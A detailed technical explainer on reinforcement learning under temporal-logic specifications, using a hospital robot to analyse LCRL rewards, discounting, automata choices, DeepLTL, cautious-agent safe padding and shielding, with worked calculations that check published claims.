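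| Step | Place | Label | Automaton state | Reward | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ward A | {A} | at A | 1 | F₂ |
| 2 | hall | {} | between | 0 | F₂ |
| 3 | ward A | {A} | at A | 0 | F₂ |
| 4 | hall | {} | between | 0 | F₂ |
| 5 | lobby | {} | between | 0 | F₂ |
| 6 | ward B | {B} | at B | 1 | F₁ |
| 7 | hall | {} | between | 0 | F₁ |
| 8 | ward B | {B} | at B | 0 | F₁ |

The second visit to either ward earns nothing. The robot earns rewards forever only if it keeps visiting both wards, as the formula requires.

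The published versions differ on how the list restarts. The rule above is the formal definition in the 2018 preprint. The software tool described in *LCRL* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2022) puts all the sets back on the list, including the one just visited, so step 8 would earn 1. With two or more sets the difference is harmless, because endless rewards still require endless visits to every set. With a single accepting set, the formal definition fails because leaving out the set just visited empties the list, so the agent never earns a second reward. The tool avoids this by putting that set back.

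A more serious problem appears at steps 2 and 7 of the table. In both, the robot is in the hall and the automaton is in "between", so the product state is the same. But the next reward is in ward B after step 2 and in ward A after step 7. A Q-table indexed by place and automaton state has one best action for both situations, so the robot is no better off than it was without memory. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that this cannot happen. They offer a proof that the frontier depends only on the current automaton state, based on the order in which their construction checks the "always" parts of the formula. The four-state machine here shows that the claim does not hold for every automaton with several accepting sets.

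One solution is to use an automaton whose states record which ward is due. Such an automaton needs only one accepting set, and the three-state LDBA that Hasanbeig and colleagues drew for this formula in 2018 is an example. The other solution is to make the frontier part of the agent's state, as Cai, Hasanbeig and colleagues did in 2021. The calculations below assume that one of these solutions is used.

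### Does the highest return give the highest satisfaction probability?

Hasanbeig and colleagues claim that a policy which maximises the expected return from these rewards also maximises the satisfaction probability. In the hospital example, whether this holds depends on the discount factor γ. The patrol has a satisfaction probability of 0 by the short way and 1 by the long way, but with γ = 0.8 the short way has the higher return, 2.50 against 2.25. Each round by the long way takes one more step, which multiplies all later rewards by another 0.8. Each trip by the short way instead multiplies their expected value by 0.9, the chance of surviving the trip. The long way therefore has the higher return only if γ is above 0.9.

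Choosing γ close to 1 is not always enough. Suppose a fast route succeeds forever with probability 0.9, giving a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise gives no reward. A slow route always succeeds but gives a reward of 1 only at every tenth step, starting with the first. The slow route is better because it satisfies the formula with probability 1.

| Discounting | Return of the fast route | Return of the slow route |
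|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at every step | 9 | 1.54 |
| 0.99 at every step | 90 | 10.46 |
| 0.9 only at steps that pay | 9 | 10 |

The first row comes from 0.9/(1 − 0.9) and 1/(1 − 0.9¹⁰). As γ tends to 1, both returns grow without limit, but the ratio of the fast route's return to the slow route's tends to 9. In the hospital, the long way's disadvantage was a delay, which matters less as γ rises. Here the slow route earns rewards less often forever. It has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.1, when the agent hardly values anything after the first reward.

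Expected return ranks policies correctly by their probability of success if discounting applies only when a reward arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first reward then counts as 1, the second as 0.9 and the third as 0.81, however many steps lie between them. Every run that keeps earning rewards forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the expected return is 10 times the probability of success.

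### What the proofs assume

In the 2018 preprint, Hasanbeig and colleagues use the same discount factor γ at every step and set it to 0.9 in their experiments. Their first theorem is that the learner finds a satisfying policy if one exists, where "satisfying" only means having a satisfaction probability above zero. With this definition, the argument works for a finite environment because an endless stream of rewards, even an unlikely one, outweighs any limited number of rewards once γ is close enough to 1.

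The second theorem is that the learned policy has the highest satisfaction probability, but a step in its proof fails. According to the proof, for any γ, the discounted return is a constant c times the probability of reaching a part of the product where the agent can visit every accepting set forever, so the same policy maximises both. In fact, c depends on the policy. It is 10 for the fast route (a return of 9 divided by a probability of 0.9) and 1.54 for the slow one.

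Discounting also affects tasks much simpler than a patrol, such as the one in their grid worlds, where the robot had to reach a target and stay there. With γ = 0.9, a detour that adds ten steps multiplies the return by about 0.35, so the learner will prefer a direct path that succeeds 40% of the time to a detour that always succeeds.

The 2019 text, which became a journal article in 2023, also defines the return with a constant γ. Hasanbeig and colleagues mention, as "a possible tuning strategy", applying the discount only when a reward arrives, but they do not pursue it because, they say, it is not central to their set-up. Their first theorem holds "with a choice of" γ, and the proof of the second assumes that γ is "properly tuned". That proof equates the return with M × Pr, where Pr is the probability of success and M is a factor that depends on the state but not on the policy. For the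 two routes, no constant γ near 1 makes this equation true, but discounting only at rewards does, with M = 10, as long as failing runs collect no reward.

The 2020 paper on the cautious agent likewise defines γ as a constant. Hasanbeig and colleagues only note that discounts may vary with the state and that earlier work has shown that such discounts preserve convergence and optimality. Discounting when the agent receives a reward becomes the rule only in the 2022 tool, with a default factor η of 0.95.

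The tool paper's formula for the return raises η to the number of rewards the agent has received in the current state. Taken literally, this makes a loop with rewards in two different states worth twice as much as a loop with rewards in one. If the fast route's rewards were spread over two states, it would be worth 18 and the agent would again prefer it. The usual Q-learning update with this discount instead applies one factor of η for every reward so far, in any state, which gives the correct values of 9 and 10.

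A run can also collect rewards before it fails. A route that collects 50 rewards and then always fails has a return of (1 − η⁵⁰)/(1 − η). With η = 0.95, that is 18.5, which is higher than the return of 18 for a route that succeeds forever with probability 0.9. The second route has the higher return only if η is above about 0.955. In a finite environment, some η is always close enough to 1 to rank the routes correctly, but a designer who doesn't know the environment can't tell which.

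LCRL also computes a satisfaction probability while it learns, but this number cannot be used to detect a bad policy. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting. It starts with the value 0 for pairs whose automaton state is a sink and 1 for all others, then repeatedly replaces each pair's value with the expected value after the best action. Because this update uses the best action rather than the learned one, the result is the probability that some policy could achieve. For the two routes it would be 1, even if the learner had settled on the fast one.

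The value can be too high even for the best policy. If someone locked ward B permanently, no policy could satisfy the patrol formula. But a robot that moved only between the hall and ward A would never enter "failed", so the value would stay at 1. In two of their grid worlds, Hasanbeig and colleagues found that their values matched the probabilities computed by PRISM, a program that works from a full model.

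### The trouble with Rabin pairs

In 2014, before LCRL, Sadigh and colleagues derived rewards from deterministic Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs (G, B) of sets of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues defined a separate reward for each pair, positive in G and negative in B, and had the agent learn a policy for each.

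Hahn and colleagues showed in 2019 that this can fail even when some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, because that policy may satisfy different pairs in different runs. For example, suppose the hospital has two docks and the formula is F G dock1 ∨ F G dock2, with one Rabin pair for each dock. The lift takes the robot to either dock with equal probability, and the robot can then stay there, so it can always satisfy the formula by taking the lift. The stairs lead to dock 1 and the ramp to dock 2, each with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot gets stuck outside. The reward for the first pair favours the stairs over the lift, because the lift reaches dock 1 only half the time, and the reward for the second pair favours the ramp over the lift for the same reason.

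With an LDBA, the robot takes the lift, sees which dock it has reached, and then makes the matching ε-move. The states that follow the two ε-moves belong to the same accepting set, so both outcomes earn the same reward. The example automaton in the LCRL tool's documentation has the same structure.

### Repairing the discount

Hahn and colleagues also proposed a different reward for LDBAs. Whenever the automaton makes an accepting transition, the run ends in success with a small probability 1 − ζ and continues with probability ζ. The agent earns a single undiscounted reward of 1 for ending in success. A run that keeps making accepting transitions will end in success with probability 1, no matter how far apart those transitions are. A run that makes only k of them ends in success with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is small if ζ is close enough to 1. On the two routes this gives 0.9 and 1. The method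 is equivalent to discounting at rewards with η = ζ, because the two values differ only by the factor 1 − η.

Both methods have a weakness when the robot can wait. If steps without a reward are not discounted, waiting in the hall for one step and then setting off is worth exactly as much as setting off now. After learning, "wait" therefore has the same Q-value as the best move, and a robot that always breaks the tie by waiting never sets off.

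Bozkurt and colleagues used two discount factors, which breaks the tie. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts later rewards by γ_B, while all other states discount them by γ. As both factors tend to 1, γ must do so faster, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. Waiting then lowers the return slightly, but in the limit the return equals the satisfaction probability. With γ_B = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the fast route has a value of 0.9 and the slow one 0.56, which is still the wrong order. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the values are 0.90 and 0.92, which is the right order.

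These settings make each reward only 0.01. Hasanbeig and colleagues object that such rewards can become sparse and small, which may slow convergence. But Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that a learner can come close to the best value of Bozkurt's objective from a bounded number of samples. There is no such guarantee for LTL itself, as a later section explains.

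In 2023, Voloshin and colleagues analysed the rule that discounts only at rewards, which they called "eventual discounting". They bounded how far the resulting policy's probability of satisfying the formula can fall below the best possible probability. The bound shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1 and grows with the number of rewards that failing runs can collect, as in the example with 50 rewards. They also made learning faster by reusing experience. The robot's movement does not depend on the automaton, so from one real step from the hall to ward A, the learner can work out what would have happened from every automaton state and update all of them.

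### Larger environments and neural networks

The early experiments used tables. The 2018 preprint repeats a test by Sadigh and colleagues in which a robot on a 5 × 5 grid must keep visiting two areas and avoid a third. The Rabin automaton had six states and gave a product with 150 states, while the LDBA had three and gave a product with 75. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that LCRL found the same paths after 50 iterations instead of 600. In a version of Pac-Man with two pieces of food, LCRL needed almost 20,000 episodes to find a stable way to win, which took about 25 steps on average. Ordinary Q-learning with a reward for winning won only occasionally.

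A table is no use when the state is a real-valued position, because the robot will hardly ever be in exactly the same state twice. The 2019 paper replaces the table with neural networks that estimate Q-values and generalise between nearby positions. The agent first explores and stores each step with the automaton state in which it occurred. Each automaton state has its own small network, trained on the steps from that state. Training begins with the networks for accepting states and works backwards, so that the value of a reward can spread to earlier stages of the task.

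Hasanbeig and colleagues had also tried a single network that received the automaton state as an extra input, either as an integer or as a one-hot code (a list of zeros with a single 1), but it performed poorly. They suspect that the network treated the automaton states as ordered. This is plausible for integers, but one-hot codes are all equally far apart, so there may be another cause. For continuous states, they claim no general guarantee and rely on experiments.

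The 2022 tool offers three learning algorithms: Q-learning with a table, the method with one network per automaton state, and an actor-critic method for continuous actions, in which one network chooses the action and another estimates its value. By default it trains for 2,500 episodes of up to 4,000 steps each, or at most 10 million steps. One of its test tasks comes from a Minecraft-like world, where the agent has to collect wood, grass and iron in that order and then reach a crafting table:

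F(wood ∧ F(grass ∧ F(iron ∧ F craft_table)))

The tool runs on an ordinary computer with 20 GB of memory. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig (2020) also used the actor-critic method to generate paths across the Melas Chasma canyon and around the Victoria crater on Mars.

All of this assumes the designer can write the formula. DeepSynth (Hasanbeig et al., 2021) is for tasks where the reward depends on a sequence of steps that nobody has specified. The agent explores and records which objects or events it encounters, and a synthesis algorithm looks for a compact automaton that fits these records. The agent then adds the automaton's state to its own, as in LCRL, and continues to learn.

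One test was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must, for instance, fetch a key before opening a door. It was the only game in a well-known Atari study in which a standard deep learner failed to score. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that DeepSynth reduced the number of iterations by two orders of magnitude compared with existing approaches. But the automaton DeepSynth learns summarises what the agent has seen, not a requirement someone has chosen, so it can guide exploration but can't serve as a constraint.

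### One policy for many formulas

LCRL has to relearn from scratch whenever the formula changes. If the hospital opened a third ward, all the Q-values for the old patrol would be tied to an automaton that no longer matches the task. DeepLTL, which Jackermeier and Abate published in 2025, trains a single policy that can follow formulas that did not appear in training.

Every way of satisfying a formula corresponds to a path through its LDBA that ends in a loop through an accepting state. Each step of the path has a set of labels that move the automaton forward and a set that the agent must avoid until then. For the patrol, one path is "reach A while avoiding unsafe, then reach B while avoiding unsafe", repeated forever. During training, the policy network receives the agent's observation and a sequence of such steps, rather than a formula. It learns to carry out many different sequences, starting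 with short ones.

When a user supplies a new formula, DeepLTL builds the LDBA and searches it for suitable paths. A second network, trained to predict how well the policy will do on a given sequence, picks the most promising one. This selection matters when a formula can be satisfied in more than one way. For example, reaching either ward satisfies F A ∨ F B, so the network can pick the one that is easier for the robot to reach from its current position.

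In tests in discrete and continuous environments, Jackermeier and Abate found that DeepLTL satisfied new formulas, including ones about infinite runs, more often and in fewer steps than earlier methods for many tasks. Its success on a given formula depends on how well the two networks generalise. Although the LDBA is exact, the robot will take the short way if the second network overestimates the value of doing so.

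## How does the cautious agent stay safe while it learns?

An agent trained only on LCRL's rewards learns about the corridor by driving into it. The 2020 cautious agent keeps those rewards but adds a second learner, which estimates the danger of each action before every step and removes any action whose estimated danger exceeds a fixed limit. The remaining state-action pairs are called the safe padding.

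### What the agent knows at the start

The agent needs some knowledge to stay safe, as a later section explains, and Hasanbeig and colleagues give it two kinds. First, it has a belief about its own dynamics, which is a guess at where each action will lead from each state. This belief may be wrong. In their grid experiment, the robot initially believes that it always moves where it intends to, although the floor is slippery. Second, it can see the labels of all states it could reach within a set number of steps, called the observation radius.

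A visible state counts as a hazard if its label would send the automaton from its current state into a sink. Hazards therefore change as the task progresses. Under ¬B U A, for example, ward B is a hazard only until the robot has visited ward A. The padding protects only the safety part of a formula, because no single label can violate a liveness property such as G F A.

The agent keeps the automaton state fixed while it looks ahead. Suppose a rule forbids the robot from entering ward B after it visits ward A, because A could contaminate it. Before the visit, neither ward is a hazard, so looking two moves ahead does not reveal that going to A and then B breaks the rule. The agent can detect that B is forbidden only once it is in A.

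### Counting where actions lead

For every state s and action a, the agent counts how often it has tried a in s, written Ψ(s, a), and how often this led to each next state s′, written ψ(s, a, s′). Its estimate of the transition probability is

P(s, a, s′) = ψ(s, a, s′) / Ψ(s, a)

Ψ starts at 1 to avoid division by zero, and ψ starts at 0. On the first try, Ψ rises to 2 and the agent also sets ψ for the observed outcome to 2, so the estimate is 1. After that, both counts go up by one at a time.

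Suppose the robot tries "right" ten times in one cell, slipping upwards on the fourth try and arriving on the other nine. The first outcome counts double, so the robot's estimate for arriving is 1 after the first try, 0.8 after the fourth and 10/11, or about 0.91, after the tenth. If the slip had come on the first try instead, the robot would have concluded at that point that "right" always leads upwards, and its estimate for arriving after ten tries would be 9/11, or about 0.82. The effect of counting the first outcome twice shrinks as the robot makes more tries.

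A single try also erases the starting belief for that state and action. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe the belief as a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities. A Dirichlet prior normally acts like a set of imaginary past observations that real ones gradually outweigh, but the update above includes none. Because the agent uses only the resulting averages, it gives an estimate based on two tries the same weight as one based on two thousand.

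The robot keeps counts for each place rather than for each pair of place and automaton state, so what it learns about the floor on the way to ward A still applies on the way to ward B.

### From counts to a risk

The agent now computes how likely it is to stay safe for H further steps from each visible cell x. It works backwards from the end of the look-ahead:

u_H(x) = 1 if x is visible and safe, and 0 otherwise

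u_k(x) = min Σ P(x, a, x′) u_{k+1}(x′), for k = H − 1, …, 0

The sum runs over the next cells x′ and the minimum over the actions a. The result, u₀(x), is the chance of staying safe if the agent makes the worst possible choice at each of the H steps. The risk of taking action a in the current state s is then

U_H(s, a) = 1 − Σ P(s, a, s′) u₀(s′)

On a grid with an observation radius of 2, the agent sees at most 13 cells, so this takes little computation.

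In the grid experiment, the robot can move left, right, up or down, or stay where it is. An action leads to the intended cell with probability 0.85, and with probability 0.15 to a random cell among the robot's own and its neighbours. If all five cells are equally likely, the random move adds 0.03 to each, which brings the intended cell's total to 0.88. Suppose the robot knows these probabilities, stands on open ground two cells away from a single hazard, and considers moving one cell closer, with H = 1. In the cell beside the hazard, the worst action is to step into it, which succeeds with probability 0.88, so u₀ is 0.12 there.

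| Where the move ends | Probability | u₀ there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cell beside the hazard | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.106 |
| one of the other four cells | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |

The products add up to about 0.23, so the risk is 0.77. This equals 0.88 × 0.88, the chance that the robot reaches the cell and then enters the hazard. Hasanbeig and colleagues set the limit, which they call the critical probability, at 0.82, so the robot may make this move. Once the robot is beside the hazard, stepping in has a risk of 0.91 and is forbidden, while moving away has a risk of 0.06.

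A one-step look-ahead therefore covers two moves, the action itself and one more. The agent starts with H equal to the observation radius, so at first it looks one move further than it can see. Cells it can't see have a value of 0, just like hazards. A robot with a radius of 2 that considers its moves reliable can always leave its field of view in three moves, so every move on open ground has a risk of 1 and only "stay" is allowed until H drops to 1. Hasanbeig and colleagues don't mention this effect, and their program may have avoided it.

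### The pessimistic and the optimistic learner

Hasanbeig and colleagues call the part that computes the risks the pessimistic learner. It forbids every action whose risk is at or above the critical probability and sorts the rest from the safest to the riskiest. The agent may choose only among the first κ actions on this list. The optimistic learner is ordinary Q-learning with LCRL's rewards. Among the available actions, the agent takes the one with the highest value of

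Q(s, a) − w U_H(s, a)

where the weight w determines how much the risk counts against the expected return. After the move, the agent updates its counts and its Q-table.

Two schedules relax the restrictions in each state as the agent visits it more often. The number κ starts at 1 and rises until it includes every action that isn't forbidden. The look-ahead H starts at the observation radius and falls to 1, which also makes more actions available, because a shorter look-ahead leaves out some of the worst-case moves and so can never raise a risk. On its first visit to a state, the agent must take the safest action, whatever the Q-values are. After many visits, only the critical probability still restricts its choice.

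### What the worst case implies

Because the recursion takes a minimum, U_H is the chance of an accident for an agent that takes the action and then heads for the nearest hazard. If the robot in the example moved away from the hazard at its second step, its chance of an accident over both moves would be 0.88 × 0.03, or about 0.026, instead of 0.77. A limit of 0.82 would be reckless if U_H were the real accident rate, but under U_H's assumption it still keeps the robot from stepping into hazards. The minimum seems intentional, since Hasanbeig kept it in his thesis and again called the estimate "pessimistic and conservative".

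Oddly, this assumption makes the robot less careful near hazards once it learns that the floor is slippery, because a robot that tried to enter a hazard would miss it more often. If the robot assumes its movements are perfectly reliable, the move towards the hazard has a risk of 1 and is forbidden. With the true probabilities, the risk is 0.77 and the move is allowed.

It is also unclear how the robot could learn this near the hazard. The risk of approaching the hazard depends on two estimates, one for the approach and one for the step into the hazard. Both start at 1, so the robot forbids both actions, and it updates an estimate only when it takes the corresponding action. Under the published algorithm, the risk therefore stays at 1. It could fall to 0.77 only if the robot applied its experience from open ground to the cells near the hazard, but the algorithm keeps separate counts for each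 cell.

To reach its target, the robot in the experiment has to cross a bridge between unsafe areas. With the true probabilities and H = 1, the risk of a step forward depends on the width of the bridge:

| Width of the bridge | Risk of a step forward |
|---|---|
| 1 cell | 0.92 |
| 2 cells | 0.88 |
| 3 cells, along the middle | 0.05 |

With a limit of 0.82, the robot can walk along a bridge only if the bridge is at least three cells wide. Every cell of a narrower bridge borders a hazard, so the worst second move always ends in an accident.

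In the hospital, the same limit gives no protection. No action is aimed at the corridor, so the worst case is not much worse than the ordinary one. For H = 1, the risk of the short way is 0.1 even if the robot knows the true probabilities, so the designer would have to set the critical probability to 0.1 or less for protection. If the robot initially believes that the short way is reliable, it estimates the risk as 0 and can learn about the corridor only by ending up there.

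### The slippery bridge and Pacman

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the agent on a 20 × 20 grid and on a version of Pacman. On the grid, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to satisfy F target ∧ G ¬unsafe. The observation radius is 2, the discount factor 0.9 and the learning rate 0.85. In Pacman, the player must eat two pieces of food in either order without being caught by any of four ghosts. At each step, a ghost chases the player with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves at random. Each combination of the player's and ghosts' positions is a separate state, so there are more than 80,000 states. In both tests, the safety requirement during training is the same as the one in the formula.

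| Task | Training episodes | Safe padding | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 500 | off | 36.48% | 63.52% |
| Grid | 500 | on | 0% | 100% |
| Pacman | 20,000 | off | 52.69% | 47.31% |
| Pacman | 20,000 | on | 10.77% | 89.23% |

These failures happened during training, which is when the padding is supposed to prevent them. On the grid, the agent also learned faster, converging after 170 episodes instead of 500. This is probably because an episode that ends in a hazard earns no reward, so a robot that survives longer has more chances to find the target.

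The grid result is less precise than it looks. Since 36.48% of 500 is 182.4 episodes, the figures are presumably averages over several runs, but Hasanbeig and colleagues don't report how many runs there were or how much the results varied. A single run of 500 episodes without an accident would be compatible with a true accident rate as high as about 0.6% per episode. The true rate can't be zero if the robot crosses a narrow bridge on a slippery floor. Even in the middle of a bridge three cells wide, the robot slips sideways in 6% of its steps, and it then has a 3% chance of slipping into the hazard as it tries to get back to the middle, which gives about one accident per 550 steps forward.

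In Pacman, the padding reduced failed episodes from about 10,540 to about 2,150. That is a large improvement, but Hasanbeig and colleagues aimed to learn a policy that "does not violate a safety requirement during learning". Staying safe is harder in Pacman because the outcome of a move depends on all four ghosts. The agent has to learn the outcomes separately for each of the 80,000 combinations, and it will see many of them only a few times. Ghosts can also corner the player, and the algorithm has no rule for when every action is forbidden. Hasanbeig and colleagues give the critical probability for the grid but not for Pacman.

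They write that the first Pacman win took 80,000 episodes without the padding, which conflicts with these figures. A success rate of 47.31% over 20,000 episodes means about 9,460 wins, so the first win must have come before episode 20,000. Hasanbeig repeated both the sentence and the table in his thesis. The number may refer to steps instead of episodes, or the two results may come from different runs. The table fits better with the 2018 preprint, where LCRL without padding mastered a similar game in under 20,000 episodes. Until someone clears this up, the 80,000 figure can't serve as evidence that the padding speeds up learning.

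Both experiments compare the padded agent only with the same agent without padding, so they show that padding helps but not whether it works better than other methods of safe exploration.

### What the theory guarantees

Hasanbeig and colleagues claim theoretical guarantees that the algorithm converges and that the final policy is optimal. They don't prove a bound on the number or probability of accidents during training, and in one place they describe the aim more cautiously, as avoiding violations "up to some probability level". Limiting the risk of each action wouldn't provide such a bound by itself. If every step had a true accident risk of 1%, the chance of at least one accident in 100 steps would be 63%.

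The agent's safety therefore depends on how well the designer chooses the critical probability and the radius. For the grid, Hasanbeig and colleagues chose a critical probability of 0.82, close to the 0.85 probability that a move goes as intended, and a radius close to the width of the gap that the bridge spans. They chose these values to illustrate the method, and they recommend conservative values when the environment is unknown. But a lower limit can forbid the only way to the target, so a designer who knows neither the slipperiness nor the bridge can't just choose the most cautious setting. The experiment shows what the padding can do with well-chosen settings, but no experiment in the paper varies them.

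Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action indefinitely, so it doesn't cover an agent that never tries actions that remain forbidden. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that restricting the choice of actions doesn't affect convergence, because Q-learning can learn the best policy while the agent follows another one, but the guarantee has the same requirement in that case.

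The forbidden actions keep their initial Q-values, which the algorithm allows to be arbitrary. Suppose all Q-values start at 5, but the real return is never more than 1. The step into a hazard then keeps its value of 5. Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions, including the forbidden ones, so it also overestimates the value of moving to the cell beside the hazard. If the designer switched off the padding after training and let the robot follow the highest Q-values, the robot would drive into the hazard. This can't happen if all Q-values start at zero, since LCRL never gives negative rewards.

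The forbidden actions can include ones that a good policy needs. Hasanbeig and colleagues also argue that the forbidden actions don't matter, because an optimal policy would never take them. This would be plausible if U_H measured the risk under a good policy. Suppose the only way to the target is a bridge two cells wide and five cells long. A robot that always heads straight across would succeed more than four times in five. With a critical probability of 0.82, all of these steps are forbidden (their risk is 0.88), so the padded robot has almost no chance of reaching the target.

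The paper acknowledges that the critical probability might affect the final policy when acting safely conflicts with acting optimally. For example, in a second grid with two ways to satisfy the formula, the agent learns different values with and without the padding. So the method learns the best policy only among those that the critical probability permits. This may be what a designer wants for a hospital, but it's a weaker claim than maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula.

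### How far ahead is far enough?

Hasanbeig and colleagues shorten the look-ahead because an agent that knows a state well can take more risk. But a short look-ahead can miss distant dangers even when the agent knows the floor well. Suppose a wet ramp in the hospital leads to a flight of stairs, and the robot can't brake on the ramp, so its first move onto it decides the outcome. With H = 1, the agent considers only two moves. If the stairs are three moves away, it detects no risk, however pessimistic it is about those two moves.

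*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the same problem with a robot that falls into a vat of acid because its look-ahead is too short. But a long look-ahead is less reliable if the agent has to learn how the environment behaves, because the learned model's errors accumulate with every simulated step. The paper's method therefore simulates only a limited number of steps and estimates the danger beyond them with a "safety critic", a separate function that the agent learns from experience.

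The effect of look-ahead length depends on the environment. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that also learns the transition probabilities during training, with fixed look-aheads from 6 to 200 steps. In their "crossroads" task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a road with a higher reward but a small risk at every step, then follows that road for 100 steps. In "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into the well. The figures below are averages over 100 runs, for the policies at the end of training.

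| Look-ahead | Unsafe episodes, crossroads | Unsafe episodes, gravity | Reward, gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In the other three tasks, the look-ahead made little difference to safety. Brorholt and colleagues did not test a look-ahead that shrinks during training, and their filter assumes the safest follow-up instead of the worst one. Still, their results make it hard to justify ending with a one-step look-ahead in every environment. One step may be enough near a hazard that the robot can step away from, but it isn't enough where risk builds up over a long commitment.

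### Assuming the safest follow-up instead

Three years after the first cautious agent, the same group changed the central assumption in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines an action's risk by assuming that the agent will afterwards take the actions it believes to be safest. Under this definition, with the 85/15 slip from above, moving towards the hazard has a risk of 0.026 over two moves. The limit can now be a number like 0.01, which is much closer to what a designer means by an acceptable risk.

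They also keep the full Dirichlet distribution, so the agent knows how uncertain its estimates are. From the expected risk and its approximate variance V, they calculate an upper value

Φ = expected risk + √(V × C / (1 − C))

such that the agent can be confident to degree C that the true risk is no higher. This follows from Cantelli's inequality, a general bound on how often a random quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount. For example, if the expected risk is 0.02 and its standard deviation is 0.05, then Φ is 0.17 for C = 0.9 and 0.07 for C = 0.5. The agent permits an action if Φ is at or below the limit. With more visits to a state, C falls towards 0, so the agent demands less confidence while its look-ahead stays the same. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest expected risk, which closes the gap in the earlier algorithm.

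Mitta and colleagues tested this on another 20 × 20 grid with a bridge. The floor was less slippery, with a 4% chance of moving in a wrong direction, and the agent looked two moves ahead. They tried three starting beliefs for the agent: equal probabilities for every outcome of an action, probabilities that made the floor much more slippery than it really was, and the correct probabilities. The results are averages over ten agents.

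| Starting belief | Risk limit | Episodes | Accidents | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all outcomes equally likely | 0.33 | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 |
| all outcomes equally likely | 0.01 | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 |
| too slippery | 0.01 | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 |
| correct | 0.01 | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| correct | 0.0033 | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 |
| none (Q-learning with a penalty) | none | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 |

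Accidents occurred in every setting. The agent with the correct belief about slipperiness had more accidents than the one that overestimated it. With the correct belief, moving to a cell beside a hazard has an expected risk of 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0096, just under the limit of 0.01. The other agent estimated the risk at about 0.047, so it avoided those cells. In this version, a robot that believes the floor is slippery is more careful, as one would expect, whereas in the 2020 version it is less careful.

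The second row shows how a strict limit can fail. An agent that knows nothing estimates the risk of every action near a hazard at above 1%, so it picks one at random. If nothing bad happens, that action becomes the safest it knows, so the agent repeats it at every later visit. In one run, the agent chose "stay" in a cell near the start and then left the cell only when it slipped. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the agent that overestimated the chance of slipping crossed the bridge only 17.6 times in 500 episodes with a 1% limit, but still had 14.5 accidents.

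Another experiment used a smaller Pacman game with one ghost and about 4,000 states. The agent knew nothing at the start, and the limit was 0.33. Training ended once the agent had won 75% of all its episodes. By then, an agent that looked two moves ahead had lost 77 times, and one that looked three moves ahead had lost 68 times. The stopping rule fixes both failure rates at about 25%, so only the counts are informative, and each comes from a single agent. Q-learning with a penalty lost all of its 1,500 games.

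Mitta and colleagues accept that their agent may never try some optimal actions because it initially overestimates their risk. They think that guaranteeing safety during learning means the agent may not explore the whole environment. But their theorem that the estimated risk converges to the true risk assumes that the agent tries every reachable state and action infinitely often, so it doesn't cover the actions that the risk limit rules out.

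Brorholt and colleagues ran into the same conflict. Their filter couldn't distinguish actions known to be risky from actions it had too little data on. In one task, an agent whose filter used single estimates of the probabilities, as the 2020 agent does, hardly ever left the area around its starting point. They therefore let the agent choose at random among all actions, including those the filter blocks, in 5% of its steps. This lets it correct overly pessimistic estimates, but it also means that the agent will sometimes, by design, take actions the filter is meant to prevent.

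## How does a shield block unsafe actions?

A shield is a component outside the learner that blocks or replaces actions that would break a requirement. Most of the work of identifying dangerous actions happens before training starts, whereas the cautious agent has to identify them while acting. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety formula and a rough model of the environment.

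### Playing against the environment

An algorithm first turns the formula into an automaton that stays in its safe states until a run violates the formula. The rough model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction, is also an automaton. It lists what may happen after each action, without probabilities. It must include every event that occurs in the real environment, though it may also include some that never occur there.

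Together, the two automata define a game. The agent chooses an action, the environment chooses one of the outcomes that the abstraction allows, and the agent loses as soon as the formula's automaton leaves its safe states. The game treats the environment as an opponent because the shield has to work for every possible outcome. The winning region is the set of game states from which the agent can ensure that it never loses, whatever the environment does.

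Suppose another floor of the hospital has a wet landing and a wet ramp above a flight of stairs, and the formula is G ¬stairs.

| Place | Action | Where the robot may end up |
|---|---|---|
| hall | wait | hall |
| hall | enter the passage | passage |
| passage | go back | hall |
| passage | go on | landing |
| landing | turn back | passage or ramp |
| landing | go on | ramp |
| ramp | brake | ramp or stairs |
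| ramp | roll | stairs |

This formula needs no memory, so the five places are also the states of the game. To find the winning region, the algorithm starts with all five and deletes states until nothing changes:

1. It deletes the stairs, because they violate the formula.
2. It deletes the ramp, because both actions there may end on the stairs.
3. It deletes the landing, because both actions there may end on the ramp.
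4. It keeps the passage, where the robot can go back, and the hall, where it can wait.

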